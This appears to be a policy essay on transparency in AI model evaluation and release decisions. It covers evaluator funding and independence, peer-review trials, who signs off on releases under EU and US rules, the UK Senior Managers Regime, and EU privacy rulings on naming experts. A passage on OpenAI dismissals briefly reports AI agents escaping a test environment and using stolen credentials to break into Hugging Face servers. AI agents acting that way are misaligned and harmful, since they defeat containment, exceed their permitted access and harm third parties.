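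Funding can compromise an evaluation even when all the authors are named. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, in a paper with a full list of authors. Readers learned that OpenAI had funded the work only in late December, shortly after the company announced a record score on the problems. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch later said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. The funding does not prove that OpenAI misused the problems, but readers needed to know about it, and the author list did not show it.

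Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce. This would make evaluators less dependent on any single developer. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, would start the fund, so the industry would need to keep its members out of decisions about who receives the money.

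Access limits what even a fully independent evaluator can find. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, outside auditors usually see only what a paying customer can see and rarely get to examine training data or internal documentation. Someone testing the public version of a model may never learn what it can do without its filters. Evaluators also need enough time. In guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI explained that early tests treated models as chatbots and judged a single answer, whereas current models use tools and work through many steps. Testing these models takes more preparation, and a few days may not be enough.

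Editing rights are easy to overlook. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR said this was because it had received sensitive information. The requirement does not mean OpenAI changed the conclusions, but without the disclosure readers would have assumed that METR had final approval of the text.

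A developer has even more control when it summarises an outside evaluator's work in its own document. In April 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included findings from Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have welfare. A day later Anthropic corrected the findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic added a note that an organisation called CAIS had contributed to one of the evaluations. These look like honest corrections, and Anthropic logged them publicly. But an evaluator's own report, if there is one, is a better source for what the evaluator found.

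Most of this information concerns organisations, so a developer can publish it without naming individual testers. Testers' personal interests sometimes matter, because people move between AI companies and the groups that test their models, and some may still own shares in a former employer. An evaluator could disclose, without giving names, that two of its five testers used to work for the developer. Colleagues in a small team could probably guess which two, but they would usually know already.

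### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has some of the most detailed rules on outside evaluators. Developers of the most capable models must have independent outside evaluators test those models for severe risks. A developer may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. It must then explain why in its report to the European Commission's AI Office. If it did use outside evaluators, it must justify its choice of evaluators and include their available reports, subject to confidentiality.

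The Code also requires developers to let evaluators control the publication of their findings, which addresses the problem of editing. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The Code does not require anyone to publish the names of individual testers.

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent testing organisations launched in late 2025, published a standard called AEF-1 on the minimum independence, access and transparency that an outside evaluation needs. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted use of advanced AI. The network consists of government bodies from Europe, North America, Asia, Africa and Australia.

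Developers have been more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", to complement a company's internal ones. That leaves the company to decide when an outside assessment is needed.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation secret. In an article summarised by the UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute advised them to explain a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous biological or cyber material and details of successful attacks. A developer can follow this advice and still reveal who tested its model and who paid them, because neither fact helps anyone build a weapon.

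If a company does not identify its evaluators, outsiders cannot check its claim that experts tested the model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a wider lack of public evidence. It scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024 about their promises, which included outside testing, and the average score was 53%. A low score could mean that a company had broken its promise or only that it had published no proof of keeping it, so the researchers recommended disclosures that outsiders can verify. The scores are now two years old, and several companies publish much more today.

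### What signed peer review suggests

Some evaluators argue for naming individuals as well as organisations. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* claims that experts with public reputations are harder to pressure or capture because their names are at stake. Forum AI is describing its own panel, so it has an interest in the claim. Academic journals have tested a similar practice in randomised trials, in which reviewers either signed their reports or stayed anonymous.

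van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, took 125 consecutive papers sent to the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and chose two reviewers for each. They picked one at random and asked her to let the paper's authors know her name, while the other remained anonymous. Editors then rated the reviews without knowing which reviewers had agreed to be named. On a scale of one to five, the anonymous reviews averaged 3.06 and the others 3.09, which is no meaningful difference. But 35% of the people asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous.

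The rating scale measured how thorough and constructive a review was, not whether it was correct. For a test of a dangerous model, correctness matters more. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper. Those who had to reveal their names were no better at finding its errors.

A later trial resembles AI evaluation more closely. Developers generally know who is testing their models, so publishing the names informs only the public. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) studied 471 *BMJ* papers whose authors would learn the reviewer's name in any case. The researchers told about half of the reviewers that their signed reports might also appear on the journal's website. These reviewers spent 182 minutes on the review, compared with 157 for the others, but the quality of their reviews was practically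 the same. They recommended acceptance 62% of the time, compared with 57% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

The journal approached 1,039 people and 55% declined, though they did not yet know which group they would be in. Most of the first-choice reviewers who declined were too busy or never replied, so it is hard to say how many were avoiding publicity. Those who agreed knew that the journal might publish their reports, and they may have been unusually confident or careful.

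Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, found seven trials of open review and pooled those that compared named reviewers with anonymous ones. The named reviewers wrote slightly better reports, by about a tenth of a point on the *BMJ*'s scale. More worryingly, they were less likely to recommend rejection. If half of the anonymous reviewers would recommend rejecting a paper, the pooled estimate implies that about 36% of the named ones would. The effect varied a lot between trials. At one psychiatry journal, reviewers recommended rejection in 18% of signed reviews and 33% of unsigned ones.

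Lenient AI evaluation could do more harm than lenient peer review, because it could put a dangerous model on the market rather than a weak paper in a journal. However, the pooled trials revealed reviewers' names only to authors or fellow reviewers, not to the public. If named reviewers go easier on authors for fear of offending them, AI evaluators may already be going easier on developers, who know their names. Publishing the evaluators' names might then make little difference to how strict they are, as the 2010 trial suggests.

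Naming evaluators to one another is a separate choice from publishing their names. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a 2022 AI conference, with 289 reviewers in each group. When reviewers could see each other's names, they posted slightly fewer comments, and the final decisions were closer to senior reviewers' scores. Junior reviewers contributed about as much either way, so there is little sign that they were too intimidated to speak, but their opinions seem to have counted for less when names were visible. An evaluation team could guard against this by having everyone write down a judgement before the discussion starts.

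These trials show only roughly what would happen in AI testing. Peer reviewers are mostly unpaid and can criticise a paper without losing access to the author's next one, while an evaluator who criticises a model may need its developer's permission to test the next. A large medical journal can replace reviewers who decline to be named, but a developer might struggle to do the same if a tenth of the people able to test a model for biological weapons risks refused. However, people who test AI for a living may be less free to refuse than volunteers. The trials give little evidence that naming individuals improves their judgements, but they also suggest that it would not make them much worse.

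### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside an AI company face a more direct risk than outsiders, because the company they may need to criticise also pays their salaries. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about the reason (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

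The dispute followed an incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term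 interests.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what the researchers had shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a real breach of confidentiality or used its policies to remove people who had become inconvenient.

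Withholding the researchers' names from the public would not have protected their jobs, since an employer knows who its employees are. Publicity may have helped them, because they could answer the company under their own names and draw attention to their letter. But they did not control how the publicity began. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals without names and later added the names, citing anonymous sources. By then, readers had seen OpenAI's claim that the three had mishandled sensitive information.

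The case does suggest that a disclosure rule should exempt employees who speak to outside investigators. An investigator like METR depends on employees who are willing to explain what went wrong. If its report had to list everyone it had spoken to, staff who feared dismissal might say less, and the company could use the list to find out who had been critical. METR can name itself and its funders and describe its access to OpenAI's systems without naming its sources.

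Employees also need to know what they may share. If OpenAI and METR had agreed in writing which staff could talk to the investigators and what information they could pass on, the agreement could help settle whether Korbak had exceeded his instructions. Neither side's public account, as Chan reported it, mentions one.

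## Publishing who approved a model's release

After a disputed launch, people outside the company usually want to know who decided to release the model. They can't learn this from a list of builders and testers, because executives can overrule testers and engineers rarely choose the launch date. The company could publish the name of the person who approved the release, but approval is easy to confuse with several other acts, and most rules that require a name require naming someone other than the approver.

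### Four acts and four people

Sign-off, as defined earlier, is a recorded decision by an identifiable person or body to approve a specific thing. Informal, unrecorded approval does not count, because nobody can later establish who gave it. A committee with a known membership is an identifiable body, but "leadership" is too vague to be one. Approval of a model in March does not cover the version with new tools that the company releases in May.

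Three other roles often accompany sign-off. Recommending means giving advice that the approver may reject. Attesting means stating that a report is true, as chief executives and finance chiefs of US-listed companies must do for their accounts. Being answerable in law means a court or regulator can penalise a person or company if something goes wrong, whoever made the decision.

Suppose a company wants to release a model that helps with laboratory work. The head of testing finds that the filter against dangerous virology questions fails once in 200 attempts, and recommends waiting two weeks for a repair. The vice-president for products reads this and approves a launch on Thursday anyway. The chief technology officer signs a statement that the safety report is accurate and complete, which is true because the report includes the failure rate. Suppose also that the law makes the chief executive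 personally answerable if the company releases a model without reasonable precautions. She was travelling that week and took no part in the decision.

If someone then uses the model to hurt people, the four have different things to explain. The head of testing gave good advice, and the chief technology officer told the truth. The vice-president took the risk, and the chief executive may have to explain why the vice-president could take it alone. If the company had published only the signature on the safety report, the public would probably blame the chief technology officer, who did not make the decision to release the model.

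### Whom the rules identify

The rules below include a vetoed bill and a company's proposal, because both went further than the American laws that legislators eventually passed.

| Rule | Person identified | Who learns the name |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, declaration of conformity | The signatory | The public for most registered systems, otherwise authorities on request |
| EU Code of Practice | Holders of four risk responsibilities, by job title if the company prefers | Possibly nobody outside the company |
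| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Neither the public nor the regulator |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Three contacts | The regulator |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The officer who signs a compliance statement | The Attorney General |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | A "primarily responsible corporate officer" | The public, unless the company redacts it |

The EU AI Act comes closest to making a name public. A provider of a high-risk system must draw up a declaration of conformity stating that the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex V requires the declaration to include "the name and function of the person who signed it" and on whose behalf they signed. Under Article 47, the provider must keep the declaration for ten years and give national authorities a copy when they ask.

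Most providers of systems that the Act lists as high-risk must also register those systems in an EU database before selling them. The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which gives the text as of July 2026, lists a copy of the declaration among the items to submit. This information should be free and open to everyone, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Once these duties start in December 2027, a rejected job applicant should therefore be able to look up who signed the declaration for the hiring system.

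She could not do the same for a system that police or border guards used on her. Providers register those systems in a restricted section, and the 2024 text of the EU AI Act's *Article 49* does not list the declaration among the information they must enter there. Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead.

The person who signs a declaration of conformity under Article 47 of the EU AI Act attests that the system complies, but might be a compliance manager who had no say in the launch. The article makes the provider, usually a company, responsible for compliance. General-purpose models don't need a declaration, so nobody signs one for the models behind Claude or Gemini.

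The Code of Practice covers those models and treats responsibility as a matter of company structure. A company can satisfy the Code by giving risk oversight to a board committee and risk ownership to the executives who run research or products. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor them, and may not also run research or products. An internal auditor or someone similar then assures the board that the arrangements work. The company must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for these tasks. This structure gives the head of products a senior colleague who checks the risks of a launch and does not depend on its success. However, the company can describe the whole structure by job title, without naming anyone.

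California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model and which "internal governance practices" they use, but it does not require any officer to sign, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025). Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation. The company faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest large developers, which have revenue just above $500 million.

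New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments in March replaced this requirement with California's wording on internal governance and dropped the requirement for a yearly independent audit.

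The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to give the regulator the names of three contacts, whose details the regulator may not include in its published list of developers. The main contact's job is to receive official inquiries, so none of the three needs any role in safety decisions. A privately held developer must also disclose everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but the regulator may still not know who approved the developer's latest model.

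The regulator could ask for more disclosure without a new law, because the Act lets it consider further reporting and publication requirements. The regulator will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already makes banks and insurers file a yearly cybersecurity statement signed by their most senior executive and their chief information security officer.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the most demanding American bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a compliance statement every year, and another within 30 days of a model's first release. The statement had to describe the tests that supported it and the materials the officer had reviewed, which would have made it harder to sign without reading the materials. An earlier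 draft, summarised by LegiPlex, required the yearly certification to be made under penalty of perjury. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 1047's successor, SB 53, as "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, published in July 2025 between the two California bills, would have required each large developer to publish a safety framework that identified one corporate officer with primary responsibility for following it. A job title might have been enough, and the company could have redacted the officer's identity for reasons such as security. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) also called for public self-certification and a law against lying about compliance. SB 53, which became law less than three months later, banned false statements but did not require developers to identify a responsible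 officer.

### Officers whom developers have named

Some developers have named senior people without being legally required to. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, would be its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's safety policy at the time, he and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its abilities, so anyone who read the policy knew in advance who the approvers would be.

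Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. A board committee can review and reverse the decision. OpenAI has named the committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, and in February 2026 it announced Dylan Scandinaro as its head of preparedness. But because the chief executive may delegate the decision, outsiders still cannot tell from these names who approved a particular model.

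Google DeepMind has named the leaders of two internal councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads one that recommends safety measures for very advanced AI. Lila Ibrahim and Helen King chair the other, which reviews the company's projects. They mostly advise or review, and they hold standing posts. A reader would also need a record of what each person did before a launch to connect them with it.

### Whether a published name leads to better decisions

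The argument for publishing the approver's name is that someone who is publicly named expects blame if the release goes wrong, and so takes more care and makes better decisions.

The first step works best for large, sudden failures. If a model helps one fraudster among millions of users, nobody may trace the harm to the launch decision, and after two years the approver may work elsewhere. Publishing the approver's name can also reduce the blame that someone else expects. The public tends to hold a famous chief executive responsible for whatever the company does, so he might welcome a document that names a vice-president as the approver.

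Psychologists have studied the second and third steps in many experiments, which Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People thought more carefully when they were told before deciding that they would have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinion they did not know. When they knew what the audience wanted, they tended to go along with it. People who learned of the audience only after committing themselves mostly defended what they had done.

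This suggests that timing matters. A vice-president who knows in March that her name will appear beside the April launch may read the test results more critically. If the company decides only after an accident to publish her name, she is likely to defend her decision to approve the launch. An approver also has more than one audience, and she knows whether her board wants the launch.

Company auditing provides real-world evidence about the effects of naming the person responsible. A senior accountant called the engagement partner leads each audit and decides whether to give the accounts a clean opinion. For a long time the public in Britain and America saw only the name of the accounting firm. Both countries then made the partner's name public, in different ways and with different results.

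In the UK, audit partners had to start signing audit reports in their own names for financial years ending from April 2009, unless they were at serious risk of violence. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li's *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013) compares UK companies' accounts and audit reports from before and after the rule, and also compares them with those of companies in other countries.

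After the rule, UK companies had smaller "abnormal accruals", which are unexplained gaps between reported profit and cash that can be a sign of manipulation. Fewer companies narrowly met a profit target. Auditors more often qualified their opinions, which means publicly recording a reservation about the accounts. Share prices also followed reported profits more closely. All four changes suggest better audits. Audit fees rose too, probably because of the extra care.

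The American rule took effect at the end of January 2017. It requires accounting firms to name the partner on a form that goes into a public database, but the audit report itself can still carry only the firm's signature. *What's in a Name?* (2019), by Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and colleagues, compared changes in the first audits under the rule with changes in several comparison groups. It found little evidence that the rule had affected audit quality or fees.

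Li worked on both studies, so different research habits probably don't explain the different results. The rules differed, however. A British partner signs the report personally, while an American partner's name appears in a database that few investors open. Signing may make people feel more responsible, but the evidence for this is poor. A well-known 2012 paper found that people reported more honestly if they signed a form before filling it in, but its journal retracted it in 2021 because some of the data were fabricated.

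The British rule also took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be strict. Foreign companies are a good comparison only if the crisis affected their auditors in the same way, which is doubtful. American partners had worked under a dedicated audit regulator since 2003 and may already have been about as careful as being named would make them. British partners had inspectors too, so regulation can explain only part of the difference.

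The crisis seems the more serious problem, and it makes the British result less convincing. That result still gives some reason to think that people take more care when they personally sign a prominent document. The AI Act will create something more like a name in a separate register, so the American result is more relevant to it, and that result is discouraging.

Approving a model's release differs from signing an audit in ways that mostly weaken the comparison. An audit partner judges another company's work and is supposed to be independent, so she resembles an external evaluator or someone who attests to a safety report, whereas the executive who approves a launch may own shares that rise if it succeeds. Partners also sign many reports, and investors can compare their records. A vice-president might approve only four models a year, and if none of them caused visible harm, readers would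 have no basis for judging her decisions.

Naming the people who approve a release might be worthwhile even if it made AI companies only slightly more careful, because a careless release could kill people, not just lose investors money as a careless audit does. But no one has measured whether naming approvers makes these companies more careful, and a study would have trouble detecting an effect with so few releases.

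The audit results also contrast with the peer-review trials described earlier, in which named reviewers were less likely to recommend rejection. British auditors became stricter when they had to sign. The difference may come from who learned their names. Most of the reviewers revealed themselves to the authors they were criticising, while the auditors' clients already knew them, so signing identified them only to investors and the public. A model's approver is in the same position as the auditors, because everyone inside the company who could put pressure on her already knows who she is.

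### Scapegoats, excessive caution and committees

A company could use a published name to shield everyone else from blame. It might have a mid-level safety manager sign the approval, keep the executives who set the deadline anonymous, and dismiss the manager after an accident. The AI Act's declaration would allow this, since the signer must state a function but need not hold a senior post. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring the signer to be the chief technology officer or someone more senior. A company could also publish the testers' recommendation beside the approval, identifying them only by role if it wished. In the invented launch, readers would then see that the head of testing had asked for two more weeks.

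Seniority does not remove the problem entirely, because when AI systems do the testing, even a senior approver may rely on their summaries of thousands of results that no person has read. Blaming her for an error she could not have found would be unfair and would teach the company little. It is fair, however, to hold her responsible for whether anyone checked the summaries.

People who fear blame may also make defensive decisions. A named officer might delay a useful model for months or demand paperwork that protects her more than the public. The higher audit fees in Britain are consistent with this, though they may also reflect useful work. Competition and revenue put strong pressure on AI companies to release models quickly, so some extra caution could correct a bias. The right amount of caution would depend on the model. A month's delay is worthwhile for a model that might help someone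 build a weapon, but not for a slightly better translation tool.

Defensive behaviour could also make releases less safe. An officer might avoid ordering a test because a bad result would be on record when she signed. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, where formal compliance hid a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Signing off on a release could come to hide the same thing. SB 1047 would have helped by requiring a description of what the signing officer had reviewed, because a thin list would have been evidence against her. SB 53 has a weaker safeguard, which requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Executives will therefore find it harder to plead ignorance.

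Many releases come out of a group discussion, and naming one person could misrepresent how the company decided. A virologist, a security engineer and a lawyer may each understand a danger that the others miss. But a group can discuss a model and still leave the decision to one member. Where the group decides, the company can name its members and explain whether the chair or a majority makes the final decision. Publishing individual votes would raise the same worry about candour as attributed minutes do in standards committees. If the company names only the committee, each member may expect to bear very little of the blame.

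### Officers who cannot say no

Naming an approver achieves little if she cannot refuse. Suppose the chief executive publicly announces a launch date and asks the safety officer to sign that evening. The officer can resign, but a replacement will probably sign the next morning. The published name then misleads the public about who decided.

SB 1047 and an early New York State Senate print of New York's bill would have required a yearly outside audit that assessed the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for compliance. An auditor could have asked whether those people had ever stopped a launch and what happened next. Neither audit requirement is in current law.

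Protection against retaliation is also uneven. California protects employees who manage the most serious risks. Developers may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, or a manager with authority over them, about a specific and substantial danger to the public. If such an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law protects reporting, so an officer who refuses to approve a launch has a better case if she also explains the danger to her superiors. New York's original Act had its own protections, which covered corporate officers, but the amendments removed them.

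Companies could address the problem themselves by publishing the officer's powers along with her name. Readers would want to know whether she can stop a release, who can overrule her, and whether the company will disclose when she has been overruled. Requiring the board to record its reasons for overruling her would make it harder to pressure her in private.

### Whether company liability is enough

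Companies might argue that nobody needs to know who approved a release if the company pays for the harm. The company chose the approver, set her incentives and can discipline her, and it has far more money than she does. Most current law follows this approach. Withholding the name also spares employees public hostility over a decision that many people influenced.

The argument is strong for ordinary harms but weaker for catastrophic ones. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear accidents can cause more damage than the industry could compensate, and that American law caps operators' liability at the insurance available. An AI company can lose no more than everything it owns, so it has no extra financial reason to avoid a disaster ten times that size. California's penalties are also small for such companies. Personal consequences could add some deterrence, although a company may cover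 its executives' legal costs and pay them enough to accept the risk.

This gap is a stronger reason to make a person answerable than to publish her name. A regulator can fine an officer without naming her publicly. Company liability also gives a developer good reason to keep a private record of each sign-off. Kierans and colleagues cite research from the nuclear industry, which found that courts and insurers look favourably on operators who document their governance well. Publication adds pressure from journalists, customers and future employers, which matters most where the regulator is weak or has no right to ask for the name.

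### The UK Senior Managers Regime

Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes the names of senior managers at financial firms public and defines their duties. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

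A regulator must approve a bank's senior manager before she takes the job. The bank gives the regulator a statement of her responsibilities and a map of how management duties fit together across the firm. A public register shows her name and role, but the detailed statement is not public. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her only if it shows that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

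The bank TSB's move to a new computer platform in April 2018 resembles a model release. Many customers could not reach their accounts after the move, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready to run the platform. The board had decided to go ahead, so Abarca was answerable for the quality of the checks in his own area. The equivalent in an AI company might be an executive who tells the board that a filter works, relying on the word of the team that built it.

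Evidence that the regime changes behaviour is limited. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, the large majority of firms said the regime had improved conduct, but they were answering their own supervisor. Regulators have rarely brought cases against individual managers, which could mean that managers now take more care or that regulators find it hard to prove what a reasonable manager would have done.

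An AI version would need a statement for the person who approves releases. It could list the models she decides on, the test results she must see first and the people who can overrule her. But a regulator would also have to judge whether her precautions were reasonable. Bank supervisors can base that judgment on decades of failed computer projects. AI regulators have far less experience, and the companies they supervise still disagree about how much testing a dangerous model needs.

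## Privacy law and the names of experts

Organisations that withhold the names of experts or staff often cite data protection, as the European Commission did for JTC 21's minutes and membership list. EU privacy law applies to these names, but it regulates disclosure rather than banning it. Whether a name can be disclosed depends on why someone wants it, whether less information would be enough, and how much disclosure might harm the person named.

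### Why a name on professional work is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This covers a virologist's name on a test report as well as her medical records. Publishing the records would normally harm her far more, but that difference matters only when someone weighs the reasons for disclosure.

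In *ClientEarth and PAN Europe v EFSA* (2015), a case about pesticide experts, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected several attempts to narrow the definition of personal data. It held that information about someone's work is still personal data, even if it is already on a public website and even if the person has never objected to its disclosure. The court also held that "personal data" is a different concept from "private life", so it made no difference whether the experts' scientific comments were a private matter.

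To publish a person's name, an organisation needs one of the legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. These include the person's consent and a legal obligation, such as a law that requires a signatory's name. A public authority can rely on a task it carries out in the public interest. A company or private standards body can rely on its own or someone else's "legitimate interests", unless the person's interests and rights outweigh them. All of these except consent require the disclosure to be necessary for its purpose.

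Consent works badly as a legal basis for naming employees, although it sounds simplest. It must be freely given, and a junior tester may not feel able to refuse her manager. She can also withdraw it after publication, when other websites may already have copied the document. A company might do better to rely on legitimate interests, tell her before it publishes her name, and take any objection seriously, since she may, for example, be hiding from a violent former partner.

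The main EU rulings concern a slightly different situation, in which someone asks a public authority for a document and the authority removes the names. EU institutions have their own data protection law, which follows the same principles as the GDPR. People who request a document from an institution normally don't have to give a reason, but they do if they want the names in it.

### The brewers' meeting

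In *European Commission v The Bavarian Lager Co. Ltd* (2010), a beer importer lost at the Court of Justice of the European Union because of this requirement. The company wanted to sell German beer in the north of England, but many pubs had contracts that tied them to British breweries. British law let some of these pubs stock a guest beer from elsewhere, on conditions that most foreign beers did not meet. Bavarian Lager complained to the Commission in 1993, and the Commission opened proceedings against the UK.

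In October 1996 Commission officials discussed the case with British officials and representatives of a European brewers' confederation. Bavarian Lager had asked to attend, but the Commission refused. The UK later changed its rule, and the Commission dropped the case. When the company asked for the minutes, the Commission removed five names. Two of the five had objected to disclosure, and the Commission could not reach the other three.

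The company won at first, when the Court of First Instance (2007) held that the public should have access to documents containing personal data unless disclosure would undermine someone's privacy. The EDPS (2010), the EU's data protection supervisor, had also argued that an institution should have to point to some harm to privacy before withholding a name.

The Court of Justice disagreed and upheld the Commission's refusal. Bavarian Lager had given no convincing reason for needing the five names, so the Commission had nothing to weigh against the participants' interests. The judges also noted that the company already had everything else in the minutes, including the opinions people had expressed at the meeting.

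The ruling does not make lobbyists' names secret in general. Bavarian Lager might have done better if it had explained that it wanted the names to check, for example, whether one of the brewers' representatives had previously worked for the officials handling its complaint.

### The pesticide experts

The ClientEarth case provides an example of a better explanation. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) asked outside experts to comment on its draft guidance about the scientific studies that companies must submit when seeking approval for a pesticide. Two campaign groups, ClientEarth and PAN Europe, requested the comments, and EFSA eventually released them without the experts' names.

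The groups already had the experts' names, biographies and declarations of interests, but not a record of who had written which comment. They therefore could not tell whether an expert with ties to the pesticide industry had asked for a weaker requirement.

The groups gave the Court two arguments. They first argued that the EU treaties require openness. The judges found this too general, because transparency has no automatic priority over data protection. The groups also argued that people suspected EFSA of bias, and cited a study that had found links between industry lobbies and most of the expert members of an EFSA working group. The judges accepted this argument. EFSA had paid the experts to help with a document that would affect companies' business, and the public needed to see how each expert might have influenced it.

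EFSA then had to show that disclosure might harm the experts, but it made only a general claim about their privacy. The Court annulled its refusal, as European Law Blog's *Public access to documents* (2015) explains.

EFSA interpreted the judgment narrowly. According to NutraIngredients' *EFSA hands over names attached to expert comments* (2015), EFSA named the outside experts but not its own staff, who it thought were already subject to enough checks. It identified the representatives of member states only by country. Someone who won a similar case about a standards committee might therefore receive a list of national delegations rather than names.

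### The vaccine negotiators

In 2020 and 2021, a small team of Commission officials and national experts negotiated the EU's purchases of COVID-19 vaccines. Each member signed a declaration that they had no conflict of interest. Two lawyers acting for 86,000 petitioners asked for the declarations and the negotiators' identities. The Commission sent a single declaration with the name, signature and date removed, and said the others were identical apart from those details.

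In July 2024 the General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled this refusal in *Courtois v Commission*. On the same day it decided a companion case, *Auken v Commission*, brought by Members of the European Parliament who wanted the contracts but had not asked for personal details. *The Commission did not give the public sufficiently wide access* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) covers both judgments, and people sometimes cite *Auken* instead of *Courtois* for the ruling on names.

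The General Court accepted that the petitioners had a specific purpose, which was to find out whether the negotiators had ties to the manufacturers. The answer could increase confidence in the vaccination programme and counter false rumours about it. The petitioners could not check for such ties without names and job titles. They had no evidence against any particular negotiator, but the judges did not fault them for this, because the petitioners could hardly investigate people whose names they did not know.

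The Commission appealed. In June, Advocate General Rantos advised the Court of Justice to reject the appeal on this point (*Opinion of Advocate General Rantos*, 2026). An advocate general is an independent adviser who does not vote on the judgment (Eunews, 2026). The Court often follows such advice, but it had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

The Commission argued that the anonymous declaration was enough and that disciplinary bodies, police and prosecutors should do any further checking. Rantos replied that nobody outside the Commission could check whether an anonymous declaration was true or complete. He added that the law allows anyone to receive such data for a good enough public purpose. The Commission also pointed out that the negotiators were technical staff who reported to a steering board. Rantos answered that officials must be impartial at every stage, including technical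 work.

The opinion is less helpful on the risk of harassment. The Commission feared that conspiracy theorists might threaten or attack the negotiators, and the General Court had accepted that unwanted contact was a real possibility. But Rantos rejected this part of the appeal on procedural grounds, because the Commission had not pointed to a specific legal error in the General Court's reasoning. If the Court does the same, its judgment will not settle how much danger justifies keeping a name secret.

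### The people who signed for companies

Vaccine negotiators acted for the public, whereas the person who approves an AI model's release normally acts for a company. *L.H. v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, also concerns people who acted for companies. L.H. asked the Czech health ministry who had signed its contracts for COVID-19 tests and the certificates for those tests. The ministry released the certificates but removed the names, signatures and positions of the people who had signed for the companies.

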